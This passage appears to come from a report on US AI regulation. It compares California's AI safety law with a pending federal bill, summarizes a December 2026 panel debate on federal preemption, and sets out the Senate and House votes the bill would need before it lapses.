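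A floor would be hard to apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". California's law is stricter than the July federal bill in requiring the company with $600 million in revenue to publish a framework. But it allows 15 days to report most incidents, while the federal bill allows 72 hours. A court might have to compare the two laws one duty at a time.

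*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that three people arguing over the bill agreed at a public debate on 1 December that AI needs more oversight, but disagreed about how much authority the federal government should have over it. Fiefia wants Washington to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and to leave matters such as children's safety and fraud to the states. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, wants one standard for all 50 states, and the privacy lawyer Alan Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

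The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill will lapse then unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require there. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override him, even if every Democrat voted for it.
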